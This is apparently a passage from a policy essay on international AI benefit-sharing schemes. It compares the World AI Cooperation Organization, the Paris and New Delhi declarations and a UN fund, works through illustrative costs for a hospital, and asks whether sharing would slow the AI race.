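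The treaty establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization can bind its members only to what it contains. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes broad aims, such as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, adds that the organisation will harmonise technical standards, help different systems work together and support open-source AI. Neither document mentions an amount that members must pay or a limit on what they may build.

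Xi made one promise that outsiders can count. He said China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, according to Инк. If 100 countries shared them equally, each would get ten places a year. But a two-day seminar and a year-long course would presumably each count as one place.

| | Who joined | Money or resources | Measurable duty on members | Duty to report |
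|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union, but not the US or UK | About $400 million committed to Current AI by a smaller group of donors | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration | At least 87 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | None | None | None |
| UN Dialogue | Open to all UN members | A $3 billion target for a proposed fund | None | None on contributions |
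| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 countries, including China and Russia | 5,000 training places, from China alone | None announced | None announced |

### Why countries share AI

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing AI into three groups. The first is to spread economic growth, better public services and other benefits to poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may share AI to win allies, open markets for its companies, or persuade other countries to accept safety standards.

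A scheme that serves one motive can work against another. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI. The financing may have helped both the buyers' economies and American exporters, but it also made the buyers more reliant on American suppliers.

Donors also have to choose what to share. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between the resources for building AI (such as computing power, data and skilled people), access to finished models, and the money that AI earns. To see how much this choice matters, suppose researchers at a hospital in a low-income country want to use AI to find tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and a donor offers help worth $1 million. The prices and quantities below are invented.

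### What $1 million could do for a hospital

If the donor gives computing time at $2.50 per chip-hour, the researchers get 400,000 chip-hours, enough to run about 46 chips for a year. They could use this to adapt an existing model to local patients, but they would first need X-rays labelled by a specialist. A radiologist who labels 50 images an hour would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to label 100,000. The researchers would also need engineers, who often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that in 2022 only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there.

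The donor could instead give the hospital the chips. The hospital would then own them but would also have to power them. If each chip used 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity cost 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill for 400,000 chip-hours would be $80,000. Power cuts would interrupt the work. With cloud computing, the hospital would avoid most of this cost, but it would need a reliable internet connection, and the donor could cut off its access.

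Access to a finished model would help sooner, because staff could use it to summarise research or give a second opinion on an X-ray without first training a model. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month in January 2025, and at that price the donor could pay for more than 4,000 people for a year. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription cost at least 20% of the average annual income in low-income countries, so few of those people would have bought one. The hospital would still need enough local X-rays to check the model's accuracy and someone who could run the test. If the model did badly on local patients, the hospital might have no way to correct it.

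With cash, the hospital could pay the radiologist, hire an engineer, buy a generator and spend the rest on computing time. It could also decide that ordinary laboratory tests and more nurses would save more lives than AI. This freedom is the main advantage of cash, but it worries donors because a government could divert the money to something less useful. Cash also wouldn't help the hospital buy chips it couldn't legally import.

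In each case, the scarcest input limits the result. Extra computing time doesn't help a team that is waiting for labelled images or has no electricity to run its model. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with internet connections and with narrow applications in areas such as health and farming, which pose less risk of misuse than general-purpose models. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study of the region found that 47% of city residents had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents, so a hospital in the capital would probably benefit long before a village clinic.

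### Does sharing deepen dependence?

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that benefit-sharing designed by the leading AI powers is likely to make those powers even stronger. They point out that developing countries have provided genetic material for medical research but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products, and have gained little from the promise that space exploration would benefit everyone. These countries are asking for control over AI as well as access to it, so that they can build their own industries and not just become customers.

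Dennis and colleagues share some of this concern and describe two ways sharing could become coercive. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Or a country could come to rely on a foreign model for its public services, and the supplier's government could then threaten to withdraw the model unless its demands were met. Foreign users lost access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 even though nobody was trying to coerce them.

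One reply is that most countries will depend on foreign AI anyway. Very few can train a frontier model, and a hospital that rejects a subsidised model may end up paying full price for the same one. This is a good reason to accept an imperfect offer when there is no alternative, but it does not justify terms that make the dependence worse, such as banning recipients from using a competitor's cloud service.

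Donors can also choose forms of help that they can't take back. A trained engineer keeps her skills, and a hospital that has downloaded a model can still run it if it has the chips. Publishing a model's weights gives recipients the most independence, but it also gives everyone else the least protection, because the developer can't recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Competition between suppliers may also help. Seventeen of the 29 countries that first signed China's agreement had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which means many governments are keeping their options open. Wiaterek and Snoeij are less optimistic because they expect the rivalry between the United States and China to increase pressure on countries to choose a side. They suggest India could demand better terms, since it is a huge market for OpenAI and Google. A small country such as Togo has much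 less to bargain with unless it negotiates as part of a group.

A country that wants control over AI may want to decide which projects get money, where its patients' data goes and which languages a model works in. This doesn't make frontier AI more dangerous, and a better-designed sharing scheme could provide it. But the country may also want to train frontier models itself, so that nobody can cut it off. That would conflict with any agreement to limit frontier development, and Dennis and colleagues warn that adding developers at the frontier could put all of them under more pressure to skip safety tests.

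### What would make a pledge work

A working pledge would first need a definition of public benefit that excluded ordinary products. "AI for health" is too broad, because it includes software sold to private hospitals at a profit. A stricter rule would count only what people get beyond what the market would have given them. It would exclude a free chatbot offered to attract future customers, and a lower price in a poorer country if the company earned more by charging it. Dennis and colleagues note that Netflix and Amazon's cloud service already vary their prices by country for commercial reasons. The rule would also exclude most of India's $250 billion in investment.

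The definition should also cover how to value gifts. A company might value a donation of computing time at $1 million because customers would pay that much for it. If providing it cost the company only $300,000, its contribution is $300,000. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the cost might be little more than the price of the electricity.

Someone must also decide who pays how much. If frontier developers had combined revenues of $200 billion a year and each contributed 0.5%, they would raise $1 billion a year, enough to reach the UN's $3 billion target in three years. Because the charge would be based on revenue, a developer that spent heavily on chips could not avoid it by reporting no profit, as it could under the Windfall Clause. But a rule does not guarantee payment. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of their national income on foreign aid, and only five of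 31 exceeded that in 2023. The fund for the ozone treaty has done better. Each rich member pays an agreed share of a budget that all the members negotiate.

The money should also add to existing aid. A government that moved $50 million from malaria treatment to AI could announce a new programme without increasing its total aid to poor countries. To prevent this, a pledge could record what each donor already spent on aid and count only increases. Company pledges should likewise add to what people would get without them. Dennis and colleagues point out that the prices of leading models have been falling quickly and that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2. Some sharing schemes may therefore pay for access that people would soon have had anyway.

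Recipients need a vote on how funds are spent, as well as consultation. If donors made every decision, a hospital that needed a radiologist might receive 400,000 chip-hours instead. The committee that runs the ozone fund has seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones, so neither side can outvote the other. An AI fund with a similar committee might buy fewer chips and more internet connections. Donors would lose some control, and a few might give less as a result.

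Finally, an independent auditor should check whether the money helped the people it was meant to help. The amount pledged, the amount paid and the computing time used can differ widely, and none of them shows whether anyone's health improved. Suppose the hospital found 250 cases of tuberculosis in the year before it had AI and 300 in the year after, while similar hospitals without AI went from 250 to 280. The AI would then probably account for about 20 of the extra cases, which on a $1 million budget is $50,000 per extra case. The auditor might reasonably conclude that the money should have gone to ordinary tests, which a donor trying to promote its own AI would be unlikely to admit.

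### Would any of this slow the race?

A well-run fund could do a lot of good without slowing the race. If a healthier and richer world adds 1 to every payoff in the original prisoner's dilemma, racing keeps the same advantage over cooperating. None of the four initiatives makes its benefits depend on how fast anyone develops AI. Even China's training places are for developing countries in general, so they do not reward countries for joining its organisation.

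Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing AI's benefits could reduce racing by leaving the loser with more, but these pledges mostly help countries that are not racing. Neither the United States nor China has used them to promise the other a share of its best systems, and seminars would do little to compensate either country for coming second.

The geopolitical motive can make sharing part of the race. Caixin Global (2026) describes China's organisation as a sign of the country's ambition to lead in global AI standards and infrastructure. The American programme to export complete AI packages has a similar purpose. If a country's hospitals and ministries tend to stay with the first system they adopt, each power has a reason to supply its system first. Sharing the means to train advanced models could also keep a country racing when it would otherwise have dropped out, as in Stafford and Trager's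 model. Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal, countries would at least adopt safety rules in return.

Contributing computing power might slow developers slightly. If every frontier developer, in China as well as the United States, had to give 10% of its chips to health research and other public projects, none would fall behind the others by complying, because all would lose the same proportion. If the computing power available for training frontier models was tripling every year, the loss would set each developer back by about five weeks, unless developers bought more chips to compensate.
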